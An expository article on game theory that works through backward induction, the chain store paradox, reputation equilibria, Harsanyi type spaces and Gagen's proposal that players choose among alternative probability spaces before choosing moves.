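# Bounded and unbounded rationality in game theory: players who compare alternative probability models

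## Games, probability models and the two meanings of "bounded"

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. The people or firms involved are the players. Each has a set of moves, and every combination of moves gives each player a payoff, a number that is higher the more that player likes the result. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the subject in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, used Robinson Crusoe to explain what was new about it. Crusoe, alone on an island, has an ordinary maximisation problem, in which any difficulty is only technical. Someone who trades with other people has to consider the choices those people make for their own ends, and von Neumann and Morgenstern found nothing in classical mathematics that dealt with this. Gagen (2013), in *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory*,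 starts from the same contrast and argues that the usual solution still omits part of the difficulty.

In the usual solution, a player uses one probability model. The player lists every way the game could go, gives each a probability, and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In other proposals, players keep several models, test them during play, or choose among them before moving.

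### A game in two stages

Gagen and Nemoto (2006), in *Variational optimization of probability measure spaces resolves the chain store paradox*, work with a game so small that it has only four endings. Player X picks 0 or 1. Player Y sees what X picked, then picks 0 or 1 too, and the game is over. The payoffs are these, with X's first:

| | Y picks 0 | Y picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X picks 0 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
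| X picks 1 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 |

A pure strategy is a complete plan that names one move for every situation the player could face. X faces only one situation and so has two pure strategies. Y faces two situations, because X may have picked 0 or 1, and so has four pure strategies: always 0, always 1, the same as X (the copying rule, y = x), or the opposite of X. Y's plan must name a reply to 1 even if X is certain to pick 0, because X needs to know what Y would do after a 1 before ruling out that move.

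With plans in place of moves, the same game looks like this:

| | Always 0 | Copy X | Opposite of X | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X picks 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| X picks 1 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 |

### Randomising

Players can also leave a choice to chance. In rock-paper-scissors this is the only safe way to play, since an opponent can exploit any pattern. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. For example, Y might toss a coin before the game starts, then copy X throughout if it lands heads and do the opposite if it lands tails. A behavioural strategy randomises separately at each point where the player moves. Gagen illustrates this with urns of black and white marbles. X draws from an urn that gives move 1 with probability p. Y has two urns, one used after X plays 0, which gives move 1 with probability q, and one used after X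 plays 1, which gives move 1 with probability r. If both of Y's urns hold equal numbers of black and white marbles, Y answers either move with 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The coin toss between copying and opposing produces the same frequencies.

Underneath any such device lies a probability space, which is a list of possible outcomes, the events built from them, and a probability for each event. Gagen (2012), in *Using strong isomorphisms to construct game strategy spaces*, illustrates the idea with dice of two, three and four sides. The two-sided die is a coin, with faces A and B and probabilities a and b that add up to 1. On the four-sided die, "A or C" is an event, and its probability is a + c. For the two-stage game with urns, the outcomes are the four pairs (x, y), and their probabilities are:

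- (0, 0): (1 − p)(1 − q)
- (0, 1): (1 − p)q
- (1, 0): p(1 − r)
- (1, 1): pr

Multiplying each by its payoff and adding up gives the expected payoffs:

X: 3 − q − 2p + pq + 3pr

Y: 1 + q + 3p − pq − pr

### Solving the game

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the table of plans, suppose X picks 1 and Y copies, so X gets 4 and Y gets 3. X cannot do better by switching, but Y would get 4 with either "always 0" or "opposite of X", so this is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium among the eight cells is the one where X picks 0 and Y does the opposite. Switching would lower X's payoff from 2 to 1, and Y already has the best payoff in that row.

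Backward induction gives the same result. It solves a game from the last move to the first, choosing the best move at each point. Y moves last. After a 0, Y gets 2 by picking 1 and only 1 by picking 0, so Y picks 1. After a 1, Y gets 4 by picking 0 and 3 by picking 1, so Y picks 0. X foresees these replies and knows that picking 0 will bring 2 and picking 1 will bring 1, so X picks 0. The moves are therefore (0, 1), and each player gets 2.

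Both would rather have (4, 3), which would give X 2 more and Y 1 more. But once X has picked 1, Y can do even better by picking 0, which leaves X with the worst payoff in the game. X can foresee this, and X could not rely on a promise from Y to copy if Y were free to break it.

The urns do not help. Y's expected payoff changes at the rate 1 − p as q rises, which is never negative, and at the rate −p as r rises, which is never positive. Y therefore does best with q = 1 and r = 0. With those values, X's expected payoff is 2 − p, so X sets p to 0.

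This algebra shows why game theorists wanted a stricter definition than Nash's. When p is 0, the rate −p is also 0. Y never draws from the urn for use after a 1, so its contents don't affect Y's payoff. Y could fill it so that r is anything up to one third, X would still have no reason to pick 1, and every such pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose plans remain best choices in every part of the game, including parts never reached, and it requires r to be 0. This stricter definition doesn't change the observed outcome of the two-stage game, because every Nash equilibrium, randomised or not, ends at (2, 2) rather than (4, 3).

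X's reasoning relied on the belief that Y would take the larger payoff. In a longer game, the player who moves first must also trust the second player to trust the third, and so on to the end. Theorists usually assume the whole chain at once and call it common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all the players are rational, all of them know this, all of them know that they know it, without end. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) restates Robert Aumann's earlier theorem that common knowledge of rationality implies that play follows the backward-induction path in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move.

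### Selten's chain store

In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten published *The Chain Store Paradox*, about a game in which this reasoning leads to advice that Selten would not have taken. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells the story in full. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one possible competitor. The 20 competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. If one does, the store either accepts the newcomer and shares the market or fights with ruinously low prices. Everyone sees each decision as soon as it is made. In each town the store makes 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if it accepts entry and 0 if it fights. The competitor makes 1 by using its capital elsewhere, 2 by entering peacefully and 0 in a price war. Selten used the story as a convenient way to describe a game and did not claim that real retailing works like this.

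It seems sensible for the store to fight early entrants to deter the rest. Trockel supposes that the first seven competitors enter and the store fights them all, earning nothing. If the next nine are deterred and stay out, the store collects 5 from each, or 45 in total, with four towns still to come. Accepting every entrant in all 20 towns would bring only 40.

*Reputation and Repeated Games* (Rasmussen, 2006) shows that backward induction rules out this plan. In the twentieth town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will accept entry and get 2 rather than fight and get 0. The competitor knows this and enters, whatever happened in the first 19 towns. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore wouldn't deter the last competitor, so the store accepts entry there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and every earlier one, so all 20 competitors enter and the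 store never fights.

Selten accepted the proof but wrote that, in the store's position, he would still follow the deterrence plan. In the same passage, quoted in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023), he wrote that mathematically trained people grant the logic of the induction but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". The paper points out that this paradox is a clash between the theory and the judgement of people who understand it, rather than a contradiction within the theory. Such a clash is harder to dismiss than one with people who do not understand the theory.

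Gagen and Nemoto reduce the story to one town and one entrant. With the entrant's payoff first, staying out gives (0, 1), entry that the store accepts gives (1, 0), and entry that it fights gives (−1, −1). Once the entrant is in, the store compares 0 with −1 and accepts. The entrant compares 1 with 0 and enters, so the predicted outcome is entry without a fight.

This small game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the entrant stays out because the store plans to fight. Neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. The entrant would fall from 0 to −1 by entering, and the store already has its best result without having to carry out its plan. But the plan is a bluff, since the store would lose by fighting an actual entrant, so subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium. The economist Thomas Schelling had called such threats incredible, and Kamiński (2017) describes how hard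 the intuition was to formalise until Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965. The store's favourite outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium that rests on a threat nobody should believe, and the entrant is worse off under it. The two-stage game differs in a way that matters for anything a cleverer player might try, because both players want (4, 3) and no Nash equilibrium supports it.

### What a model describes

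Writers on these games use "model" for probability descriptions of different things. The numbers p, q and r originally represented the contents of urns, so they described how players randomise their own moves. Y can choose q and r at will, and no observation could prove Y wrong about them.

A model of an opponent is different, because the opponent's behaviour can show it to be mistaken. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, wants players to treat games like the chain store as problems for a single decision-maker: at every move, the player puts a subjective probability on each later choice in the game and then works backward. In the two-stage game, X may be sure that Y will answer a 0 with a 1 but unsure what Y will do after a 1. If r now stands for the probability X gives to Y's copying a 1, picking 1 is worth 1 + 3r to X and picking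 0 is worth 2, so X should pick 1 whenever r is above one third. Likewise, the entrant in the small chain store game should come in whenever it puts the chance of a fight below one half. The algebra is the same as before, but r is now X's opinion about Y, and X cannot make Y copy by preferring a model in which Y copies.

Models may also describe chance, meaning anything no player controls. The weather is the textbook example, but the most influential use in this literature concerns the chain store. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, supposed that the competitors are not quite certain which game they are in. With some small probability, the store profits from price wars or can only fight. They modeled this as a draw made by nature before play begins in the first town. Trockel explains that a little doubt is enough to make early price wars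 profitable, since each one raises the probability that later competitors assign to facing such a store.

The three uses of probability models call for different tests. When a player models their own randomising, it makes sense to ask which choice gives the highest payoff. A player must first test models of opponents and of chance against the evidence, however favourable they would be if true.

### Two ways of being bounded

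The perfectly rational agent of economic theory knows all the available options, foresees their consequences and can solve the resulting optimisation problem. In 1955 Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", proposed replacing this agent with a kind of rational behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that living organisms actually have, in a passage that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon's favourite example was chess. In principle, the method that solves the two-stage game also solves chess, but it would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a neater example, in which a person must bet on a remote digit of π. To be fully rational, this person must work out the digit, even if the prize isn't worth the effort.

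The chess player and the gambler know exactly what problem they face but lack the means to finish the calculation. Some game theorists build this limit into the rules of the game. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, for instance, a "complexity bounded" player uses at least one tick of the game's clock every time they compare two things.

The term "bounded rationality" has broadened since Simon's day. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), calls it "something of a catch-all phrase" for nearly every departure from perfect rationality, from psychological biases to limits on communication. It can also cover a limit on the range of models a player considers, which has little to do with computing power. A player can solve the two-stage game without a computer. Selten's game with 20 towns is also easy to solve, because backward induction takes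 only a paragraph of reasoning, even though a complete plan for the store has to cover about 1.7 billion situations (each earlier town may have seen no entry, peaceful entry or a fight).

The competitor in the eighth town has watched the store fight seven times in a row. If this competitor's only model is one in which the store never fights, even a flawless calculation can be useless, because the model gave probability zero to what has already happened. A different model might help, but more computing time would not. A player can therefore be unbounded in computation and tightly bounded in the models considered, or the reverse, so establishing one kind of limit proves nothing about the other.

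Selten thought that explaining how people play the chain store game would take a theory of limited rationality, in which the human players are the limited ones. Gagen instead counts a player who keeps to the single standard model as only boundedly rational, because that player considers too few models. This is a limit only if comparing models gives a player something that one large model does not already provide, and neither of the small games settles that by itself. The copying rule, after all, was among Y's four plans from the beginning and was ruled out in the standard analysis.

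## How standard theory puts every possibility into one model

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted a way to describe a game that could not leave anything out. The theorist lists everything a player might know at each point and every move open to the player there, then uses the list to form every complete plan. In Gagen's account, each plan then gets a probability, and the only condition is that the probabilities add up to 1. Any way of randomising over plans corresponds to some choice of these probabilities.

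### Complete plans and Kuhn's theorem

Y has four plans in the two-stage game, so a mixed strategy for Y consists of four probabilities, three of which can vary freely because the four must sum to one. Y's two urns involve only two numbers, q and r. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that this difference never affects the result for players with perfect recall, who never forget anything they once knew or did. For every mixed strategy of such a player, there is a behavioural strategy that gives each ending of the game the same probability, whatever the other players do.

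The reduction is easy to carry out for Y. Two plans answer a 0 with a 1, namely "opposite of X" and "always 1", so q is the sum of their probabilities. Two plans answer a 1 with a 1, namely "copy X" and "always 1", so r is the sum of those. To go the other way, Y starts with the urns and multiplies:

| Plan | Reply to 0 | Reply to 1 | Probability with two urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − q)(1 − r) |
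| Copy X | 0 | 1 | (1 − q)r |
| Opposite of X | 1 | 0 | q(1 − r) |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | qr |

The third free number describes how Y's reply to a 0 is correlated with Y's reply to a 1. No play of the game can reveal it, because X makes only one move and Y gives only one of the two replies. Y might toss a coin between copying and opposing, toss a coin between "always 0" and "always 1", or draw one of the four plans with equal chances. These mixed strategies differ, but q and r are one half in all of them, so X faces the same odds.

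Without perfect recall, the equivalence can fail. Suppose a player picks 0 or 1 twice and has forgotten the first move by the time of the second. The player can randomise and still make the moves match by tossing a coin beforehand to choose between "0 both times" and "1 both times". Two separate coin tosses would produce a mismatch half the time, and separate draws guarantee a match only if the player always picks the same number. A player who remembers the first move can randomise it and then repeat it.

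By Kuhn's theorem, every way Y could randomise is a point in a square with sides q and r. The copying rule is the corner where q is 0 and r is 1, and the backward-induction plan is the opposite corner. Comparing several models of Y's randomising would therefore seem to mean comparing points in this square, which ordinary maximisation already does. Gagen accepts that the larger space contains all these distributions but argues that some of them lose properties inside it, such as the number of directions in which they can vary.

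### Averaging over models of an opponent

The same square can hold X's opinions about Y. Suppose X considers two models, one in which Y copies and one in which Y follows backward induction and does the opposite. X gives the first a probability of w and the second a probability of 1 − w. With the payoffs from the table of plans, X's expected payoffs are:

- X picks 1: 4w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 3w
- X picks 0: 3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w

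X should pick 1 when w is above one half. The threshold was one third when X was sure that Y would answer a 0 with a 1, because a higher w then raised only the value of picking 1. Here, a copying Y would also answer a 0 with a 0, which is worth 3 to X rather than 2, so a higher w also raises the value of picking 0, though by less.

Under Bayesian averaging, X acts on a mixture of the models without deciding which one is right. In the mixture, q is 1 − w and r is w. When w is 0.4, X picks 0 and expects a payoff of 2.4.

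A player who averages over possibilities can still learn. Suppose X and Y play two rounds and Y follows the same rule in both. Y's first reply shows X which rule it is, so in the second round X can get 4 from a copier by picking 1, or 2 from an opposer by picking 0. Before play begins, X's expected payoff from the second round is therefore 4w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 2w. When w is 0.4, this is 2.8, compared with 2.4 for a player who learned nothing. A single model of both rounds already includes this gain, as long as it covers Y's second reply after every possible first round. A defender of the standard theory can therefore treat much of what others call testing a model as conditioning on evidence inside a larger one. Some decision rules do not average in this way, but most of game theory depends on it.

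### Types

Only X has to guess in the two-stage game, since Y sees X's move before replying. When both players have to guess, each must also guess what the other is guessing. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, gives the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's costs to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this infinite regress was the main reason theorists had made so little progress with games whose players do not know all the rules.

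Harsanyi represented everything a player privately knows as the player's type. A firm's type, for example, includes its costs, its financial resources and what it believes about the other firm. The theorist then adds an imaginary lottery before the first move, in which nature draws a type for each player. All the players know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only their own type. This turns ignorance of the rules into uncertainty about a chance event, which game theory could already handle.

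Other kinds of ignorance can be modelled in the same way. If one player does not know whether a certain move is open to an opponent, Harsanyi treats the move as open but perhaps with a payoff so low that the opponent would never choose it. If nobody knows some fact, each player averages over its possible values and uses the expected payoff in place of the unknown one. This approach relies on what Harsanyi called the Bayesian hypothesis, that a player assigns a joint probability distribution to all the independent unknowns and maximises expected payoff.

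A short list of types can describe an endless chain of opinions. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, gives an example with two players who can each choose a or b, and two types of each player:

| Type | What this type believes about the other player |
|---|---|
| 1A | Certain: chooses a and is type 2A |
| 1B | 0.3: chooses a and is type 2B; 0.7: chooses b and is type 2B |
| 2A | 0.5: chooses a and is type 1B; 0.5: chooses b and is type 1A |
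| 2B | Certain: chooses b and is type 1B |

Type 1A is certain that player 2 will choose a. Since 1A is also certain of facing type 2A, 1A is certain that player 2 thinks player 1 is equally likely to choose a or b. At the next level, 1A is certain that player 2 assigns probability one half to player 1 being type 1B, who expects player 2 to choose b with probability 0.7. Every further level of beliefs can be worked out from the same table.

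But the table covers only a few of the possible chains of opinion, and the same might be true of any list of types. Mertens and Zamir (1985) resolved this question in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information* by building a formal model of Harsanyi's infinite hierarchies and showing that the hierarchies themselves form a game of Harsanyi's kind. They also showed that a game with finitely many states can approximate any such game.

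Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave another construction in 1993, and Siniscalchi sets out its steps. They start with every hierarchy of opinions a player could have. The first level is an opinion about the basic facts, the second is a joint opinion about those facts and the opponent's first-level opinion, and so on. The opinions have to be joint because a player who expects a rational opponent must expect each move to come with a belief that justifies it. They then discard the hierarchies that contradict themselves, such as those whose second level implies a different opinion about the basic facts from the first. For each remaining hierarchy, they use a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov's about random processes to replace the infinite list of opinions with one probability distribution over the basic facts and the opponent's entire hierarchy.

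Some of these distributions still give weight to opponents who contradict themselves. Brandenburger and Dekel discard those too, then any that give weight to opponents whose distributions were just discarded, and so on. The hierarchies that survive every round make up the universal type space. They correspond one-to-one with all possible beliefs about the basic facts and the opponent's type. This construction and that of Mertens and Zamir both rely on topological assumptions about the basic facts, but Heifetz and Samet proved in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (1998) that a universal space exists without them.

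Harsanyi's format can therefore express any coherent chain of probabilistic opinions about a given list of basic facts. However, the list must be fixed beforehand and the construction cannot add to it, a restriction related to what Savage called small worlds. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi distinguished consistent games, where a single basic distribution can produce all the players' opinions, from inconsistent ones, where none can. He showed that this distribution is essentially unique in a consistent game.

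### Putting the players' own choices into the model

Harsanyi's lottery determines payoffs and opinions, but the players choose their moves afterwards. Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) puts those choices into the model too. A state of the world specifies everything any player might be unsure of, including each player's move. Each player knows only that the true state belongs to a certain group of states. Players know their own moves, so a player makes the same move in every state of such a group. The player is rational if no other move has a higher expected payoff, given that the true state is in that group.

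Aumann then assumes that the players start with the same probabilities over the states, known as a common prior, and that every player is rational in every state. Under these assumptions, the players' moves form a correlated equilibrium. It is as if a chance device privately suggested a move to each player, with odds that everyone knows, and no player could gain by disobeying while the others obeyed.

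Aumann's example is the game of chicken, where two players each yield or dare. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both dare, both get 0. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, each expects 4⅔. Now suppose three states are equally likely: both yield, only the first yields, and only the second yields. A player who yields knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding is worth 4 and daring would be worth 3½. A player who dares knows that the other is yielding, and gets 7 instead of 6. Neither player wants to switch, and each expects 5, which no mixture of the game's Nash equilibria can give to both.

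Each player in this model has settled on a move and doesn't have to toss a coin. The probabilities measure the other player's uncertainty about that move. A state of the world fixes a player's decision before the player makes it, which may seem odd. Aumann replies that the players remain free, because the states describe the game as seen by an outside observer who doesn't know what they will choose.

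Correlation does not help X and Y reach (4, 3). Suppose X picks 1 in some state with positive probability. In that state, Y must plan to answer a 1 with a 0, because otherwise Y would expect more from "opposite of X", which is never worse and is strictly better against a 1. X would then get 1, although picking 0 guarantees at least 2. Under Aumann's assumptions, X therefore never picks 1, and Y answers the 0 with a 1. If X gives copying a probability above one half and acts on it, X must believe that Y has other payoffs or is not fully rational, or must start with different probabilities from Y's.

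Aumann considers the common prior the only part of the model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. The argument for it is that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's claim depends on it. Without a common prior, the theory rules out very little. Aumann gives a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss and each player has a clear best move. He shows that with different priors, both players can rationally choose a different move, each expecting to win 3.

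X and Y can also reach (4, 3) if they have different priors. Suppose Y is certain that X will pick 0 and settles on "always 1", which does as well as any other plan if X picks 0. X is certain that Y has done this, and picks 1. Each has maximised given their own beliefs. But Y now sees a move that Y thought impossible, and if Y reconsiders, the better reply is 0.

### A small chance of a tough store

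The chain store paradox is the best advertisement for putting more into the model. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, keep the common prior. With probability δ the store is tough and prefers to fight. Otherwise it is weak, like Selten's store, and only the store knows which it is. The payoffs in each town are as follows, where a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1:

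| | Competitor | Weak store | Tough store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | a | a |
| Store accepts entry | b | 0 | −1 |
| Store fights entry | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Selten's payoffs fit this pattern after a rescaling that does not affect anyone's choices. Subtracting 1 from the competitor's payoffs of 1, 2 and 0 and halving the results gives 0, ½ and −½, so b is ½. Subtracting 2 from the store's payoffs of 5, 2 and 0 and halving the results gives 1½, 0 and −1, so a is 1½.

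The store's reputation is the probability that competitors currently give to its being tough. In the last town, a weak store has no later competitors to deter and accepts entry, so the chance of a fight equals the store's reputation. The competitor gains b from peaceful entry and loses 1 − b in a fight, so it stays out if the store's reputation is above b.

With two towns left and a reputation below b, a weak store might spend 1 on a fight to deter the last competitor. If a weak store always fought, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If a weak store never fought, a fight would prove that the store was tough, so a weak store would want to fight too. In equilibrium, the weak store fights just often enough for a fight to raise its reputation to exactly b. The last competitor is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out with probability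 1/a. The weak store's expected gain from the fight is therefore a × 1/a = 1, which equals its cost.

Since a tough store always fights, Bayes' rule gives the reputation after a fight as the old reputation divided by the chance of a fight. For the new reputation to be b, the chance of a fight must be the old reputation divided by b. This is above b, and so enough to keep the competitor out, when the old reputation is above b². The same argument for three towns gives b³, and with n towns left the threshold is bⁿ. With Selten's payoffs it falls quickly:

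| Towns left, counting this one | Reputation needed to deter entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

Kreps and Wilson trace the play for a starting reputation of one in ten and b equal to one half. In a chain of 20 towns, the first 17 competitors stay out, because one in ten is above one in 16. The store never has to fight them, since everyone knows that even a weak store would fight in the early towns. With three towns left, the reputation is below one in eight, and the competitor enters. A weak store then fights one time in three, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.4. If the store accepts, it reveals that it is weak, and the last two competitors enter in peace. If it fights, its reputation rises to one in four, and the next competitor is indifferent. In Selten's original units, a weak store expects 17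 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91 from the whole chain, while a store known to be weak gets 40.

As the number of towns grows, the weak store's average payoff per town approaches a for any positive δ, however small, but it is 0 if δ is exactly 0. A competitor who rounds a one-in-a-million possibility down to zero can therefore make a large mistake, and the backward induction in Selten's game depends on this rounding.

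Kreps and Wilson report Paul Milgrom's observation that deterrence can survive even when every competitor knows that the store is weak, provided they are unsure whether the other competitors know it. The store then fights to appear strong, although it has not really deceived anyone. Selten's proof needs the store's weakness to be common knowledge, which Kreps and Wilson consider a very strong assumption for real life. The proof still holds for the game that Selten described, but they claim that real stores and competitors play a slightly different one.

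The result also depends on which doubts the model includes. When Kreps and Wilson have the store face a single competitor repeatedly, with each unsure of the other's payoffs, both have a reputation to protect. A weak competitor may keep entering and a weak store may keep fighting, each hoping that the other will give up first. Peaceful deterrence turns into a price war in which both lose money in the short run. In a single round of the two-stage game, a small doubt has no effect, because Y has no later rounds for which to build a reputation. X still needs w to be above one half.

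### Events with probability zero

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of what the player has just seen, so it is undefined when that probability was zero. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, this can happen in two cases. Early in the chain, even a weak store is certain to fight, so the rule does not apply if the store accepts. Late in the chain, the store may fight when competitors are already sure that it is weak. In both cases, Kreps and Wilson set the store's reputation to zero, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary".

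Some other choices would work, but not all. In the example with a starting reputation of one in ten, suppose a store accepts an early entrant and its reputation drops to one in 12. Since this is still above one in 16, the same later competitors would stay out. Accepting would cost the store no future business, so a weak store would accept, and the equilibrium would fail. Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium requires the reputation to fall below one in 16. The equilibrium therefore depends on what competitors would believe if a store accepted an early entrant, even though they never see this happen in equilibrium.

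Such opinions can also support a stranger equilibrium, in which the first competitor enters and even a tough store accepts. This can happen with two towns, b equal to one half and a starting reputation of two thirds. The tough store accepts because the second competitor would treat a fight as evidence of weakness and lower the store's reputation to one in four. Bayes' rule does not rule out this opinion, because a fight had probability zero. Kreps and Wilson exclude the equilibrium by requiring that fighting never make a store look weaker than accepting would. Their solution is then essentially unique, but the requirement comes from their judgement of what is sensible, not from the probability model.

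*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives a general way to handle moves that should never happen in equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, players have beliefs at every point in the game about what has happened so far, even at points that play should never reach, and each decision must be part of the best plan from there on, given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies, which includes following Bayes' rule wherever it applies. A single probability distribution over the whole game does not supply all of these beliefs, so the theorist has to add others for use after unexpected moves.

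Siniscalchi describes conditional probability systems, which contain a separate distribution for each situation a player might be in, connected by Bayes' rule where possible. Lexicographic systems rank several distributions, so that a player can use the second for events to which the first gives zero probability. With Pierpaolo Battigalli, Siniscalchi has built a universal type space for conditional systems. This keeps everything in one mathematical object, but a player with such a system still holds several probability models and moves from one to another when the evidence requires it. Unlike a player who invents a new model after a surprise, this player has all the replacements ready before play begins.

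### Beliefs that no model can contain

Another difficulty remains even if players never see anything surprising. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler (2006) proved that every model of what players believe about each other leaves something out if the players can use enough logic. They call a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others, an assumption. They then consider a situation in which Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

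In one paradox, Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to Bob is correct, and she has no reason to believe it is wrong. If she doesn't, then that assumption is mistaken, and she does believe it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the situation is impossible. A model that contained every possible belief would have to include this situation, so no such model exists.

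In the formal version, Ann and Bob each have a set of states, and in each state a player considers certain states of the other player possible. The player believes a statement about the other if it is true in all of those states, and assumes it if it is true in all of those states and no others. A model is complete if, for every statement about one player that is true in some state, the other player has a state in which they assume it.

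Counting shows that no model can let each player assume every non-empty set of the other's states. If Bob has two states, they form three non-empty sets, and Ann needs three states to assume each of them. Her three states form seven non-empty sets, so Bob needs seven states, and Ann then needs 127. The number of states needed keeps growing, and a theorem of Georg Cantor's shows that infinite sets of states don't solve the problem.

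This argument counts sets that nobody could describe, which a player might reasonably ignore. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem is stronger because it concerns only statements that players can express in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". Every model has a gap at one of a short list of fairly simple statements, such as "Bob considers everything possible" or "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

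This does not contradict the existence of the universal type space, because constructions of that space use topological or other mathematical conditions that restrict the sets of states on which players can have beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler show that a restricted language can also avoid the problem. Complete models exist if players can say "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but cannot say "not". They also exist if players only need to be able to believe each possible statement, not assume it. The problem does not arise if only one player's beliefs about the other need to be complete.

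A theorist can still add a particular possibility, such as a tough store or a Y who copies. These limits matter more for proofs that rational players will follow backward induction, because some of these proofs need a complete model. Battigalli and Siniscalchi gave a complete model in 2002, and Brandenburger and Keisler point out that it works by restricting, in effect, the language in which the players form beliefs. Even a complete model can be awkward to use. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Supplement to "Admissibility in Games"*, discuss their result that, under certain conditions, a complete model has no state in which the players are rational, assume that the others are rational, assume that the others assume it, and so on without end.

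## Choosing a probability space before choosing a move

Gagen and Nemoto let each player choose among many probability spaces, most of them smaller than the standard one, whereas standard theory handles a missing possibility by enlarging its single model. They argue that the smaller spaces lose something when a larger one absorbs them. A player picks a probability space, finds the best choices inside it, then compares the results across spaces. Gagen writes the standard problem as this same search with an added constraint that restricts each player to a single space, and objects that nobody has proved this space to be the best one.

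Each player chooses a probability space only for their own moves, but payoffs depend on both players, so both have to evaluate every pair of spaces. The players exchange no messages, which Gagen uses to distinguish the proposal from Aumann's correlated equilibrium, where a chance device privately suggests moves. Y can link a reply to X's move without such a device because Y sees the move.

Gagen and Nemoto use "space" for a whole family of probability models, such as all coins, biased or not, together with the numbers a player may still vary. In the usual sense, a coin with a 50% chance of heads is a probability space by itself. A player chooses a smaller space by fixing or linking some of the variable numbers before optimising over the rest.

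### The two-stage game in four spaces

In the two-stage game with moves x and y, the payoffs are 3 − 2x − y + 4xy for X and 1 + 3x + y − 2xy for Y. The standard space has three free parameters, p, q and r, one for each urn. Optimising over all three gives the backward-induction payoffs, (2, 2).

Now suppose Y adopts a space in which y = x. Since x is 0 or 1, xy also equals x, and the payoffs simplify to 3 + x for X and 1 + 2x for Y. Y has nothing left to choose, X picks 1, and the players get (4, 3).

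In a space where y = 1 − x, the product xy is always 0. X's payoff becomes 2 − x and Y's becomes 2 + 2x, so X chooses x = 0 and both players get 2.

Y can also ignore X's move and draw every reply from the same urn, so that q and r are equal. The expected payoffs are then 3 − 2p − q + 4pq for X and 1 + 3p + q − 2pq for Y. X wants to match Y's more likely move, while Y wants to pick the opposite of X's, so neither can settle on a definite move. The only equilibrium is p = q = ½, where each player has an expected payoff of 2½.

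| Y's space | X gets | Y gets |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2 | 2 |
| y = 1 − x | 2 | 2 |
| y independent of x | 2½ | 2½ |
| y = x | 4 | 3 |

Gagen and Nemoto compared the first and last of these in 2006, and Gagen added the other two in 2012. Y controls the choice of space and takes the one with the copying rule. X can do the same calculation, so X expects this and picks 1. In the third row, Y does better by ignoring X's move than by playing the best response to it. This could not happen to someone deciding alone, for whom free information is never harmful.

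The book divides Y's options more finely. Y has two replies to settle, one for each move X might make, and can fix either of them at 0 or 1 or leave it free. Gagen solves all nine combinations:

| | Reply to a 1 fixed at 0 | Reply to a 1 left free | Reply to a 1 fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reply to a 0 fixed at 1** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 3 |
| **Reply to a 0 left free** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 3 |
| **Reply to a 0 fixed at 0** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |

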